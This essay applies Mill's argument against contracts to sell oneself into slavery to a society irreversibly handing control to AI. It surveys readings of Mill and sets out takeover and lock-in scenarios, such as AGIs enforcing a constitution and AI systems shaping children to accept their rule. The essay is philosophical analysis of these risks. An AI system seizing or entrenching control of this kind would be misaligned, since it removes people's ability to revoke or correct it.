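# Mill's Argument Against Selling Oneself into Slavery, Applied to Irreversibly Handing Control to AI

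## The slavery contract and the question it raises about AI

A slavery contract, or self-sale, is an agreement to become another person's slave for life, with no right to withdraw. In his 1859 book *On Liberty*, the British philosopher John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) used it to mark a limit on what individual liberty includes. He agreed with the law of his day that such contracts were void, because the seller uses his liberty once in order to end it.

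A few recent writers on artificial intelligence (AI) imagine people giving more and more of their decisions to AI systems until they cannot take them back, and compare the result to slavery. If the comparison is more than rhetoric, Mill's reason for refusing to honour a contract in which one person sells themselves into slavery might also be a reason for a whole society not to hand its government permanently to machines. This question needs care because Mill's position on the slavery contract is already hard to reconcile with the rest of what he believed.

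### Mill's general rule

Mill's harm principle is that society may use power against an adult's will only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, "either physical or moral", is not enough. Others may reason or plead with him, but they may not force or punish him. The principle covers the pressure of public opinion as well as the law. Mill based it on utility, by which he meant the permanent interests of people who can learn and improve, and he declined to rely on any idea of abstract right. He excluded children and what he called "backward states of society", which he thought a despot could legitimately rule if the despot actually improved them.

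The harm principle puts self-regarding acts beyond society's power. An act is self-regarding if it directly affects only the interests of the person who does it, or if any others it directly affects have given free and undeceived consent. Only direct effects count, since almost anything a person does eventually affects somebody else. For example, Mill would have the law leave an ordinary drunkard alone, but he thought it could fairly punish a man already convicted of drunken violence just for getting drunk again, because this man's drinking endangers other people.

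Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) gives standard examples, including seatbelt laws, drug laws, and doctors who withhold facts from patients about their condition. According to the same encyclopedia's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, Mill gave two explicit reasons for opposing paternalism. He thought that politicians would abuse the power, and that even honest ones would judge a person's good less well than the person does. Neither reason counts against paternalism that succeeds in doing the person good, so neither rules out paternalism by a ruler who is both incorruptible and a better judge.

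Mill thought the law should treat a contract to sell oneself into slavery as void, for the seller's own sake. This looks like the paternalism that his harm principle rules out, because the seller chooses the contract and seems to harm only himself.

### Tool, delegation and handover

"Giving decisions to AI" can mean three different arrangements, and the differences matter for Mill's argument. In the first, a person uses AI as a tool. Suppose a city's finance officer asks an AI model to draft next year's budget, reads the draft, changes a third of it and puts her own version to the council. The model may have influenced her a great deal, but she made the decisions and the council voted on them.

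Delegation means letting someone or something else make decisions for you while keeping the power to take them back. A benefits office delegates when an AI system approves and refuses claims, caseworkers review a sample of the results and hear appeals, and the minister can switch the system off and soon have staff deciding claims again. The system makes the decisions here, and most claimants may never deal with a human. A single adoption figure can cover both this office and the finance officer with her draft. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites US census data showing that 33% of firms with at least 250 staff used AI in January 2026 and 42% did by August. These figures measure how many firms use AI but not how much any of them lets AI decide.

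In a handover, people transfer decisions to AI systems and can no longer reverse the transfer by their own action. For example, AI systems might set a country's taxes, direct its police and run its courts, with no working human veto. Parliament might still meet and vote to end the arrangement, but the vote would change nothing, because every office needed to carry it out would answer to the AI systems.

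Delegation differs from handover in that delegated authority can be revoked, in practice and not only in law. The number of decisions involved does not matter. An AI system could settle ten million benefit claims a year under delegation, and a handover could cover a single function, such as command of an army. In his history of popular government, Mill describes a time when people came to want magistrates who would be "their tenants or delegates, revocable at their pleasure". He did not think revocable rulers were enough protection, since a majority can use them to oppress everyone else, but he took it for granted that a free people could remove them.

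In the benefits office, the minister could keep the legal right to switch the system off but lose the practical ability to run the office without it, because the caseworkers left years ago and nobody remaining understands the rules well enough to decide a claim. Legally, this would still be delegation. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a 2026 study by Moon and Boudreaux for the research organisation RAND, recommends that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making if they needed to. It says this would require maintaining human expertise and institutional knowledge. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux adds that the loss of human agency may have no clear turning point. If he is right, a society could pass from delegation into handover without doing anything that resembles signing a contract. Mill's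 seller, by contrast, makes the contract on a particular day, and a court can refuse to enforce it.

### What lock-in adds

Lock-in is a state in which some feature of society, such as a policy, an institution or a ruler, cannot be changed for a very long time. The term concerns how long something lasts, whereas a handover concerns who can reverse a transfer of power. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the founder of a group called Formation Research, takes "a long time" to mean centuries, millennia or longer, and traces the idea of AI lock-in to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2005.

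"Lock-in" can include states that people are able to leave, although the word suggests otherwise. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill is especially worried about some cases in which powerful people could change course at any time but never do. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature becomes locked in at a given moment if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. MacAskill concedes that this definition is imprecise, because nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty counts as notable.

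MacAskill sorts his cases by the technology that produces them. For a comparison with Mill it is more useful to sort them by what stays fixed, and his examples can do that work too:

- **A locked-in policy.** Two countries sign a treaty and build all their military and police AIs to enforce it. Governments on both sides may come and go, but the terms of the treaty stay as they were.
- **A locked-in institution.** A dominant power trains an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with abilities as broad as a human being's, to enforce a constitution. It stores copies in several places and reloads the original from time to time to check that later versions have not drifted. Ordinary laws can change under such a constitution. The body that guards it stays.
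- **A locked-in decision-maker.** MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AGI to imitate his personality, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Any policy and any office could change at Stalin's word, for as long as the regime lasted.

Mill's slave is closest to the last of these. His master may feed him well this year and badly the next, or move him from the fields to the house, but the contract settles for life who makes those decisions. A society that had handed control to AI could be in the same position even if its laws changed every month, so a busy and responsive government would not prove that its people could still remove it.

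A handover can also happen without lock-in. An AI government might break down after ten years or give power back voluntarily. This would still have been a handover, though a short one, because the people under it could not have ended it themselves. Mill's argument is about permanent arrangements, so it applies most directly to a handover that is also a lock-in.

### The comparison in print

Few writers have compared reliance on AI with selling oneself into slavery, and those who have did so briefly. The most direct comparison is in *How AI Threatens Human Freedom*, a March 2025 essay by Brian Patrick Green, director of technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. When people delegate a job to another person, Green observes, someone still knows how to do it and can explain it, but nobody can count on that with AI. People who stop doing a task lose the skill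 for it, and where an AI does something no human ever could, they depend on it from the start. Green thinks delegating to AI is worthwhile in most individual cases, but he worries that these choices could together create a world in which people choose their goals but can't reach any of them without a machine. Even the goals may not remain their own, since recommendations and nudges can shape what people want.

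Green argues that even if people would choose such a future voluntarily, that is no excuse for it, and he doubts that their choice would be voluntary in the sense of informed consent. He says that if we see someone trying to sell himself into slavery, perhaps without realising it, we owe it to him and to ourselves to stop him. Green accepts that people already depend on fire and electricity, but he thinks that depending on something else for one's thinking is different.

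Green does not name Mill. On slavery he cites Hegel and Hegel's interpreter Alexandre Kojève, and he does not set out the comparison as a step-by-step argument. His comparison also differs importantly from Mill's case, because the people in his essay still give the orders, while someone who sells himself into slavery no longer can. Green calls these people "enslaved masters" and argues, following Kojève, that a master who can do nothing for himself is at the mercy of the slave who does the work.

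Green also relies on the seller's ignorance, but Mill did not need a special rule about slavery to deal with ignorance. He thought a bystander may seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. The slavery contract is a harder case because Mill's ban makes no exception for a seller who knows what he is doing. An argument from Mill against a handover would also have to apply to a well-informed society, and Green's essay does not offer such an argument.

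In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Joshua Krook (2025) of the University of Antwerp imagines an AGI that acts in humanity's best interests and decides so much better than people do that insisting on one's own choices only brings worse results. He likens this to a conservatorship, in which the law puts a guardian in charge of someone who cannot manage their own affairs. Krook writes that people could keep their agency and do worse, or submit to the AGI "as something of a slave". This is closer to Mill's contract than Green's picture is, because another party makes the decisions.

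### How much people already delegate

Neither future has arrived, but people have begun to delegate on a large scale. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to Plus subscribers worldwide, promising in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that they can take on "ongoing responsibilities". Dots can complete tasks on a person's computer on their own initiative, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Users keep some control. A Dot starts a refund request only after the user approves it, and US subscribers can approve purchases through a ChatGPT wallet, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. Keverenge adds that Dots will soon get their own email addresses. AI also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. At Anthropic it was writing 80% of production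 code by June, as Stan reported in *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (2026). At Google it was writing 75% of new code in April, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Some of the work goes beyond writing code to order. In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026).

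All of this is still delegation, not handover. A subscriber can cancel, an engineer can reject the code, and a laboratory could go back to human programmers, though slowly and at great expense. Customers and companies also made these choices themselves, and no society has made them for all its members.

The question is whether Mill's reason for voiding a contract to sell oneself into slavery also counts against a society permanently handing control to AI, even if its members understand the handover, choose it freely and expect to gain from it. The main objection is that a person has only one life to give away and cannot get it back, whereas societies have often withdrawn authority from rulers who expected to keep it.

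## How Mill's argument against self-sale works

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill gives two reasons for refusing to enforce a contract to become a slave, and whether his argument extends to a whole society depends on which reason it rests on. People's wishes change, so they often need binding agreements even about things that concern only themselves, and Mill thinks they should generally have to keep them. But he notes that courts do not enforce agreements that violate third parties' rights, and that they sometimes release a person from an agreement because it would injure him. His example of an injurious agreement is the slavery contract, which he says would be "null and void; neither enforced by law nor by opinion" in Britain and most other civilised countries.

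### The two arguments in the passage

Mill explains this exception in eight sentences without separating the steps. The two numbered arguments and their names are a reconstruction.

The *purpose argument* is that self-sale defeats the aim for which society protects choice:

1. Society leaves a person's self-regarding choices alone out of consideration for his liberty.
2. A person who sells himself into slavery gives up every later use of his liberty.
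3. The sale therefore defeats the purpose for which society lets him dispose of his own life.
4. A principle does not protect an act that defeats the principle's own purpose.
5. So the principle of liberty gives society no reason to uphold the sale.

The *evidence argument* is about what other people can know:

1. A person's voluntary choice is evidence that what he chooses is desirable to him, or at least bearable.
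2. When an arrangement lasts for years, the evidence that it still suits him is that he stays although he could leave.
3. A slave cannot leave.
4. So the fact that he is still a slave is no evidence that slavery suits him.
5. So society loses its usual ground for presuming that the arrangement is good for him.

The weak point of the purpose argument is step 4, Mill's claim that freedom cannot require a person to be "free not to be free". This is not a logical truth, though it sounds like one. Mill protects many choices that reduce a person's liberty, including the ordinary drunkard's, so reducing liberty can't be enough to put a choice outside the principle's protection. The argument has to rest on the fact that self-sale leaves the person with no liberty for the principle to protect. It therefore applies only where someone permanently gives up all, or nearly all, of their liberty.

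The evidence argument covers more cases than the purpose argument but is less decisive in each. A man who binds himself to one employer for twenty years keeps his evenings, his vote and his religion, so he has not abdicated his liberty. But nobody can infer from his turning up in the fifteenth year that he still wants the job. The two arguments also differ over a contented slave. The purpose argument still counts against his contract, because he has given up his liberty even if he is happy. The evidence argument implies only that outsiders cannot tell from his staying whether he is happy.

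It is also unclear what Mill meant by the "purpose" of protecting choice. Just before, he says that letting a person pursue his good in his own way usually serves it best. If the purpose is the person's good, a sale defeats it only if slavery is bad for the seller, so the purpose argument depends on the evidence argument to remove the presumption that it isn't. If the purpose is liberty itself, the purpose argument doesn't need the evidence argument, but Mill then seems to value liberty apart from the good it does. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin took this second view. According to Pérez Salazar, in *Mill on Slavery, Property Rights and Paternalism*, Dworkin thought Mill had added an appeal to the absolute value of choice to his utilitarian case. Fuchs, in *Autonomy, Slavery, and Mill's Critique of Paternalism* (2001), replies that Mill remained a utilitarian throughout. On his reading, Mill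 uses at least three senses of autonomy and links them to utility, and this link explains the slavery case too.

### Deciding before experience

The evidence argument takes up little space in *On Liberty*, but Mill had worked it out more fully eleven years earlier in *The Principles of Political Economy*. In section 10 of the last chapter, he considers when governments may override people's judgment of their own interests. He keeps his usual presumption that people judge their own interests best, except for infants and others who cannot judge at all. But he makes another exception for competent adults who try "to decide irrevocably now" what will be best for them at some distant time.

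Mill thinks a person's judgment deserves deference when it rests on actual experience, especially present experience. An irrevocable engagement doesn't meet this condition, because the person decides before he has had the experience and can't change the decision "even after experience has condemned it". If he keeps up an arrangement for ten years, that gives others good reason to think it benefits him only if he was free to end it. Otherwise they know only that he once agreed, perhaps when he was young and had no real knowledge of what he was undertaking, and Mill says any presumption based on that is "commonly next to null".

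The word "commonly" matters because some sellers would know what they were doing. Suppose a freed slave offers to return for life to the master he served for ten years. He knows the house, the work and the man, so he is deciding from experience. The evidence argument is weaker against his contract than against a newcomer's, but it still has some force because his master may turn cruel, or die and leave him to an heir he has never met. Pérez Salazar points out that the master can also reinterpret the terms later, and that only the master can end the arrangement, which he can do at any time. The purpose argument applies to the returning slave as fully as to anyone else.

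The power to leave gives other people evidence about how an arrangement is going, and it lets the person in it get out if it is going badly. An inspector could replace some of that evidence by asking a slave whether he is content, though the answer would be poor evidence if his master could punish him for it. But even if the slave answered honestly that he hated his life and wanted to go, courts would still send him back to work if the contract were enforceable.

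Mill's example in the *Principles* is marriage, "the most important of all cases of engagement for life". Self-sale was illegal in Mill's Britain, but almost every wife entered a contract she could not leave. As Pérez Salazar recounts from *The Subjection of Women*, a husband took his wife's property, had sole legal rights over their children and could compel her to return if she left. Mill called her a willing slave. The slavery contract was therefore an extreme version of an arrangement he saw around him and wanted to reform.

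### What the law refuses to do

Mill concludes only that a contract to sell oneself into slavery is void, which is weaker than readers may expect. He does not propose to stop anyone from becoming a slave or to punish anyone for trying. Pérez Salazar compares the contract with gambling debts, which a legal system may refuse to enforce even though it allows gambling.

Suppose a man sells himself to a farmer for life in return for the payment of his family's debts. Under Mill's rule, nobody arrests him, and he can live on the farm and obey the farmer until he dies. But if he leaves in the third year, the farmer can't have the police bring him back, and the neighbours shouldn't shame him into returning. In Rome, until the emperor Diocletian prohibited self-sale, the authorities would have returned him by force.

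Refusing to enforce the contract suits both arguments. Once the contract is void, the man on the farm can leave at any time, so his staying is again evidence that he finds the arrangement at least endurable, and he has not given up his liberty. Mill therefore does not need the much stronger claim that society should forcibly prevent every choice that ends a person's freedom to choose, and nothing in the passage commits him to it. But the remedy works only where the permanent arrangement needs other people's help to last. Some acts, such as suicide, are irreversible without anyone's enforcement, so a court has nothing it could refuse to enforce.

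In an 1871 letter to the American economist Henry George about Chinese immigration, Mill discussed "coolie" contracts, under which labourers bound themselves to a particular employer abroad for a fixed term. He called this slavery. He knew that the contracts had no legal force but observed that people made them anyway, and, as Pérez Salazar quotes him, he thought that making it "a penal offence to enter into them" would curb the practice. So here he wanted a criminal penalty, even though the arrangement was not permanent. Schwan (2013), in *J. S. Mill on Coolie Labour and Voluntary Slavery*, argues that the letter is a problem for the standard interpretations, which all assume that permanence is part of what Mill objected to.

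The letter is about one trade, and Mill may have had reasons beyond the labourers' own good. Pérez Salazar suggests that servile labour also harms a free economy, which would bring the contracts under the harm principle. A simpler explanation, which Mill doesn't give, is that a court's opinion that he may leave does little for a labourer who is thousands of miles from home, has no money, and depends on his employer for food and lodging. He is in the same position as the minister who may legally switch off the benefits system but has no staff left to replace it. If this is right, voiding a contract protects a person only when he can actually leave, and a fixed term doesn't protect him if he can't leave before it ends.

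### "Far wider application"

Mill says that his reasons for rejecting the slavery contract are "evidently of far wider application", but that the necessities of life limit them. These necessities continually require people to accept particular restrictions on their freedom, though not to give it up. Anyone who takes a job or signs a lease accepts such a restriction, and a society in which nobody could do so would hardly function.

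Mill doesn't list the further cases, but his next remarks show the direction of his thinking. He argues that people who have bound themselves to each other, in matters that concern no third party, should be able to release each other. Even without mutual release, he thinks perhaps every contract should allow some freedom of "retractation", or withdrawal, except those about money or money's worth. He cites the Prussian writer Wilhelm von Humboldt, who held that contracts for personal services should bind only for a limited time and that either spouse should be able to end a marriage simply by declaring the wish to.

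Mill finds Humboldt's view too simple. A person who has encouraged someone else to build a life around his promise has obligations to that person, and parents have obligations to their children. Mill says these obligations should make little difference to a person's legal freedom to leave, but a great difference to his moral freedom. He thus extends the slavery argument mainly to other contracts, to give people ways out of them. Several of his interpreters have used it to forbid dangerous activities, but Mill does not.

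### What the refusal protects

Most of the scholarly dispute is about whether Mill could refuse the slavery contract without giving up his opposition to paternalism. The answer depends largely on what one thinks the refusal protects. John Hodson's *Mill, Paternalism, and Slavery* (1981) and Archard's *Freedom Not to be Free* (1990) both address the question. *More on Self-Enslavement and Paternalism in Mill* (1989) is a short note defending Mill's consistency.

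David Brink argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Mill's argument protects a person's use of his powers of deliberation. Liberties matter because people need them to exercise those powers, so the case for liberty is also a case against a liberty to permanently undermine that exercise. Brink accepts that refusing to enforce the contract is paternalistic but considers it a principled exception, which he calls "autonomy-enhancing" paternalism. He adds that selling oneself is not a basic liberty. Brink's reading fits Mill's words about purpose well. It also applies beyond contracts, since a drug that permanently destroyed a person's judgment would raise the same concern without a master.

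Gerald Dworkin drew a broader rule from the passage, that paternalism is justified only when it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person concerned. Sneddon (2001), in *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*, notes that Dworkin applied it to compulsory motorcycle helmets and seatbelts, and to fluoride in the water supply. These cases are far from slavery, since a rider without a helmet has not abdicated anything, and Mill thought people who knew the risks of a dangerous act should be free to take them. Sneddon's own criticism is that freedom matters only as a means to autonomy, which comes in two kinds. "Shallow" autonomy belongs to single choices, and "deep" autonomy to a person who rules his own life. A man could autonomously choose to sell himself and still cease to be an autonomous person, and Sneddon thinks society may limit the choice to protect the person.

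In *Mill on Liberty*, Ten (1980) tries to make the case against self-sale without relying on paternalism. He imagines a man who voluntarily sells himself into slavery and, after a few years, detests his life. The work has damaged his health and he refuses to obey, so the slave-holder goes to court. If the court enforces the contract, it helps one person harm another who no longer consents. The case lies between self-harm and harm to others because the slave did once consent, but Ten suggests Mill could treat it as harm to others, which brings it under the harm principle. Preventing harm to others is never enough to justify interference, so one also has to weigh the disadvantages of interfering against those of not interfering, and here the harm is very grave.

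This weighing keeps Ten's reading from condemning contracts in general, since almost every lawsuit over a contract forces somebody to do what he no longer wants to do. It also leads Ten to accept a milder kind of slavery. He thinks courts should enforce a slavery contract if it came up for renewal often and limited what the master could demand without the slave's present consent. The slave would give up his freedom for each period but could decline the next one. Like Mill, Ten would let a person serve another for life if he keeps choosing to. Ten's reading matches Mill's remedy better than Brink's does, because the wrong it identifies happens when the master uses the law to enforce the contract. Its weakness is that Mill lists the slavery contract among agreements that injure the person who makes them. The coolie letter is also a problem for it, because those contracts were temporary.

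Donald Regan goes further and treats the later self as literally another person. In his main example, as Ten describes it, a motorcyclist rides without a helmet, has a serious accident and comes to reject his old attitude to risk. Regan counts the rider and the patient as two people, so a helmet law prevents harm to others. Ten's objections are convincing. If a man once embezzled money and committed an assault, and ten years later is honest but still violent, Regan would punish him only for the assault. But if the assailant and the reformed embezzler are different people, prison holds an innocent man along with the guilty one. The theory also has the strange result that a helmet law could protect the rider from injury but not from death, because a fatal crash leaves no later self to harm. These objections don't apply to Ten's own account, which needs only one person who has changed his mind.

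Joel Feinberg asked instead how voluntary the choice was. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) reports that Feinberg would let the state prevent self-regarding harm only when the conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or briefly while the state finds out whether it is. A choice fails the test if the chooser is incompetent, under duress, manipulated or mistaken about the consequences, or if circumstances temporarily distort his judgment. Many real slavery contracts would fail, because people who offer to sell themselves are usually desperate. A calm, well-informed seller might pass, and Feinberg's test would then give the state no ground for stopping him.

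Arneson, who is stricter still about paternalism, separates freedom, the opportunity to act on one's desires, from autonomy, by which he means a person's right to make voluntary choices about his own life and answer for the results. Paternalism may leave someone with more freedom later, but it always takes some of his autonomy now. Arneson's priority is nearly the reverse of Sneddon's. His view makes a paternalistic defence of Mill's exception very hard to give, since selling oneself could be an autonomous choice like any other.

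The readings lead to different verdicts on the same cases. Proponents of the readings state some of the verdicts below themselves, and the others are inferences from their positions.

| Reading | Lifelong contract, informed seller | Short renewable contract | Riding without a helmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brink: use of deliberative powers | Void | Probably enforceable | Unclear, since Mill never says how far the exception goes |
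| Gerald Dworkin: wider future freedom | Void | Unclear | The law may require helmets |
| Ten: harm to an unwilling person later | Void | Enforceable | No helmet law for informed adults |
| Regan: harm to a later self | Void if the seller comes to reject his earlier attitude | Enforceable if his attitude stays the same | The law may require helmets |
| Feinberg: voluntariness | No ground for stopping it | No ground for stopping it | No helmet law for informed adults |
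| Arneson: autonomy as a right | No paternalistic ground for refusing it | No paternalistic ground for refusing it | No helmet law for informed adults |

### Trading freedom for other goods

Ten also makes a serious objection to Mill's wording. People regularly give up some freedom for income and comfort, and they are often right to. Mill never says that a bargain must leave a person with more freedom than he had before. He considered Mormon polygamy a direct infraction of the principle of liberty, yet he opposed interfering with it because the women had entered it voluntarily. If other goods can outweigh some loss of freedom, it is not obvious why a high enough price could never outweigh losing all of it.

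Some libertarians use an extreme case to make this point. A woman's son will die without treatment that costs $10 million. A rich man will pay for it if she becomes his slave, and she values her son's life above her freedom. If the contract is void, she can still promise to serve, but the rich man knows she could leave once her son recovers, so he may not pay. Refusing to enforce the contract is less restrictive than forbidding it, but it still takes away the power to bind oneself, which someone might desperately need.

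Mill has a partial answer, because he exempts contracts about money. The woman could borrow the $10 million, and a court could make her repay what she is able to without ordering her to live in anyone's house. But few people could repay such a sum, so she might not find a lender. The rule against slavery contracts might then be a disaster for her. The purpose argument does not help much, since her purpose was to save her son and the sale would have achieved it.

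The evidence argument is stronger because it does not require freedom to be worth more than everything else. On this argument, some people would gain from selling themselves, but a court cannot reliably identify them beforehand, and an enforceable contract would also bind those who had made a mistake. Mill can therefore defend a general refusal to enforce such contracts while admitting that it will sometimes do harm. This utilitarian defence depends on facts, and it would be much weaker if there were a kind of permanent bargain that almost nobody came to regret.

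Another version of the objection compares slavery with employment. *Historical and Modern Arguments Against Contractual Slavery* describes a paper by a "J. Philmore", who argued that selling oneself and renting oneself out to an employer are morally equivalent. They differ under the evidence argument, because an employee who comes to work on Monday could have resigned on Friday, so her coming is some evidence that the job suits her. If she cannot afford to resign, the difference is smaller, and the argument also counts against her employment, though less strongly than against slavery.

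### Nozick's view

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick maintained in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that slavery contracts were permissible. Long's *Slavery contracts and inalienable rights* explains why the question divides libertarians. They want as much individual liberty as possible, which counts against slavery, but they also believe that each person owns himself, and an owner may normally sell what he owns. Stephen Kershnar's *A liberal argument for slavery* (2003) defends the contract without relying on ownership. It argues that a person can waive his right not to be enslaved, like other rights, and that nobody violates the right if he waives it voluntarily. Kershnar concludes that the law ought to permit the contract, given the general presumption in favour of free contracts.

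A first reply is that the argument from self-ownership proves less than it seems to. A man who owns himself may work for a master every day of his life, and Mill would let him. To become a slave in Nozick's sense, he must also be able to commit the police to bringing him back after he changes his mind. Other people would have to supply that force, and his owning himself does not oblige them to. A libertarian can answer that every contract relies on other people to enforce it. Courts use force against a builder who takes payment and never builds, and nobody thinks that losing interest excuses him.

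Ellerman (2024) replies differently, agreeing that a legitimate institution needs consent but denying that consent is enough. He argues that any practice that in effect treats a person as a non-person violates rights that the person cannot give up, even by consenting. One of Ellerman's examples is coverture, the old form of marriage in which a wife lost her separate legal identity. Democratic countries abolished it even though women consented to it. This argument would answer the cases of both the contented slave and the well-informed seller. But it relies on inalienable rights, and Mill declined to base his argument on abstract rights.

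Mill and Nozick disagree about why courts should enforce contracts at all. Mill thinks that enforcement generally serves the people who make contracts, and that their choices are the best available evidence of what serves them. An agreement that takes away a person's future choices removes that evidence, and with it much of the reason for enforcing the agreement. This will not persuade someone who thinks that a signature transfers rights whatever happens to the signer afterwards, because he never relied on that evidence.

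*Historical and Modern Arguments Against Contractual Slavery* compares the slavery contract with the "pact of subjection", an undemocratic agreement by which a people gives up governing itself and submits to a ruler. If his view allows voluntary consent to make one person a slave for life, it is hard to see why it would not also allow the unanimous consent of a whole people to give them a permanent master.

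## Which permanent choices the argument covers: slavery, death and self-binding

Mill cannot have objected to the slavery contract only because it was permanent, since he let adults risk even their lives if they understood the danger. A people can also make permanent choices without giving itself a master, such as flooding a valley to build a reservoir or selling an island to a neighbour.

Permanent choices differ in what the person can still do afterward. After death, nobody is left to regret the choice or make another. A person who sells himself into slavery may regret it every day but cannot act on his regret. Self-binding means removing one of one's own future options to protect other aims or choices, and the person keeps the remaining options. Mill does not compare the three himself, but the comparison matters here because a permanent transfer of decisions to AI could resemble slavery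 or self-binding, depending on what it transfers.

### Mill's silence on suicide

The purpose argument seems to condemn suicide along with self-sale, since a person who ends his life also gives up every later use of his liberty. But Mill never drew this conclusion. *John Stuart Mill*, an editors' introduction in the University of Utah's archive The Ethics of Suicide, finds no discussion of the ethics of suicide in his works, only a passing remark in *Utilitarianism* about the German writer Novalis. Mill had reasons to think about the subject. His close friend Eyton Tooke died by suicide in 1830, as did Mill's brother George in 1853, and in his *Autobiography* Mill recalls asking himself, during a depression that began when he was twenty, whether he was bound to go on living. The philosopher Elijah Millgram suggests that Mill avoided the topic because the debate was so fierce that taking either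 side would have put readers off his other views.

The editors say Mill could have thought suicide wrong because it limits freedom, or permissible because a dead person is "neither free nor unfree". His wording in the slavery passage slightly favours the second view. He says the seller is "thenceforth in a position" that no longer has a presumption in its favour, because the seller is no longer staying in it voluntarily. This describes someone who lives on in a bad situation, and a dead person is not in any situation.

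The evidence argument hardly applies to death. It concerns an arrangement that continues for years while outsiders wonder whether it still suits the person in it, and death leaves no such arrangement. Mill's reasoning can cover suicide only through the purpose argument, and only if the purpose is that people should go on having liberty. Suicide does not defeat the purpose of ensuring that nobody has to live without liberty.

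In his essay "Paternalism", Gerald Dworkin thinks rational people would not agree to an absolute ban on suicide but would accept an enforced waiting period, because people often make this decision in a state of fear or depression that will pass. For him, irreversibility is only one of three warning signs, along with a decision being far-reaching and being dangerous. He observes that taking up chess may be hard to undo but does not put a person's whole way of life at risk.

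A waiting period helps people who decide in haste. It would do little for Mill's slave, who may have considered the sale calmly for a year and come to hate it in the third year of his service. Similarly, a decade of debate before a society votes to hand control to AI might improve the decision, but it would not help anyone who later found that the decision had been wrong.

### Why a later self does not explain death

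Ten reads the slavery passage to mean that the law wrongs the slave by helping his master harm him after he has stopped consenting. An instantly fatal choice cannot be wrong in this way, because nobody is left to withdraw consent. Ten makes this point against Donald Regan and Terry Kogan, who treat a person's later self as somebody else. In his chapter on paternalism, republished on The Victorian Web as *Weak Paternalism*, he quotes Kogan's admission that suicide is "a purely self-regarding action", since no future self will exist to reject it.

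Ten extends the point to severe brain damage. A person who never regains consciousness, or who can no longer form new values, cannot renounce his old ones. Ten then shows that Regan's theory can even count against motorcycle helmets, because by saving lives they would increase the harm people do to others. On this theory, a rider who dies harms only himself, but one who survives with injuries and regrets the ride has harmed another person.

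This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to justify safety laws in general by appealing to the later self. It is less serious for Ten's own account of slavery, which only has to explain why courts should not force people to stay in an arrangement they want to leave. A choice that this account doesn't cover can still be worse than slavery. If an AI system killed everyone, for example, the harm principle would be grounds for condemning whoever had recklessly built it, without any appeal to the slavery contract.

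The brain-damage case has a more troubling parallel. Suppose a society hands control to AI systems, and the systems bring up its children so that none of them can imagine wanting to govern. Nobody then would be living under AI rule unwillingly, so Ten's reading would give no ground for objecting to it. Ten notices a similar danger in interference with children, who may come to approve of it because it has shaped their values, and calls this "manufactured consent". The purpose argument still counts against such a handover because it does not depend on anybody's regret.

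### Who can end the arrangement

Unlike death, slavery is reversible. Masters have freed slaves, and slaves have escaped, bought their freedom and won it by revolt. Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, when Mill was twenty-seven, so he knew that a slave might not remain one for life. But a slave does lose the power to end his condition himself.

Two men might sell themselves into slavery on the same terms, and one master might free his slave after five years while the other never does. In their third year, neither man can leave, and the first has no more right to his freedom than the second, only a more generous master. Mill's rule makes both contracts void from the start, when nobody can know which man will be freed. A servant who works in one house for fifty years serves longer than the first man, but she is not a slave, because she could leave on any morning.

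Mill wanted people bound by a contract to be able to leave it if the other party released them, and also to be able to withdraw on their own. A slave can never withdraw, though a generous master may release him.

Mill's objection is therefore best understood as being about who can revoke the arrangement, not whether it lasts forever. Ten's wording seems to count against this interpretation, since he says that slavery is different because the slave gives up his freedom "completely and permanently". But the renewable slavery contract that Ten would enforce supports it, because that contract is acceptable only if the slave can decline to renew it. If only the master could decline, monthly renewal would give the slave no protection.

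Duration still affects how much a person loses. A ten-year service contract with no way out ends without the master's permission and may leave the servant with decades of freedom, so the purpose argument is much weaker against it than against a sale for life. The evidence argument is about equally strong against both while they are in force.

Mill's objection would apply even if people expected AI rulers to return power once humanity was ready for it, because a master can also free his slave.

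### Ulysses at the mast

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to tie him to the mast and to refuse any later order to untie him. While the song lasts, he looks much like Mill's slave, because he is desperate to get away but cannot free himself, and the people who could release him refuse. Yet hardly anyone thinks the crew wrong him. Gerald Dworkin explains that they may ignore his change of mind because he asked them to guard against exactly that.

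The economist Thomas Schelling gave everyday examples of self-binding in his Tanner Lecture. He would like to decide now, irreversibly, not to eat dessert at dinner, smoke a cigarette with his coffee or watch the late film, because he knows he will want to when the time comes. Like Ulysses, he wants to put one particular thing out of his own reach without putting somebody else in charge of his evenings.

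The main difference between Ulysses and the slave is how much control each gives up, and for how long. Ulysses gives up only the option of going to the Sirens. His instructions do not allow the crew to choose the next port, spend his money or sell him, and he is their captain again once the ship has passed the island. A slave's master can do all these things, as well as anything else he later decides to do with the slave.

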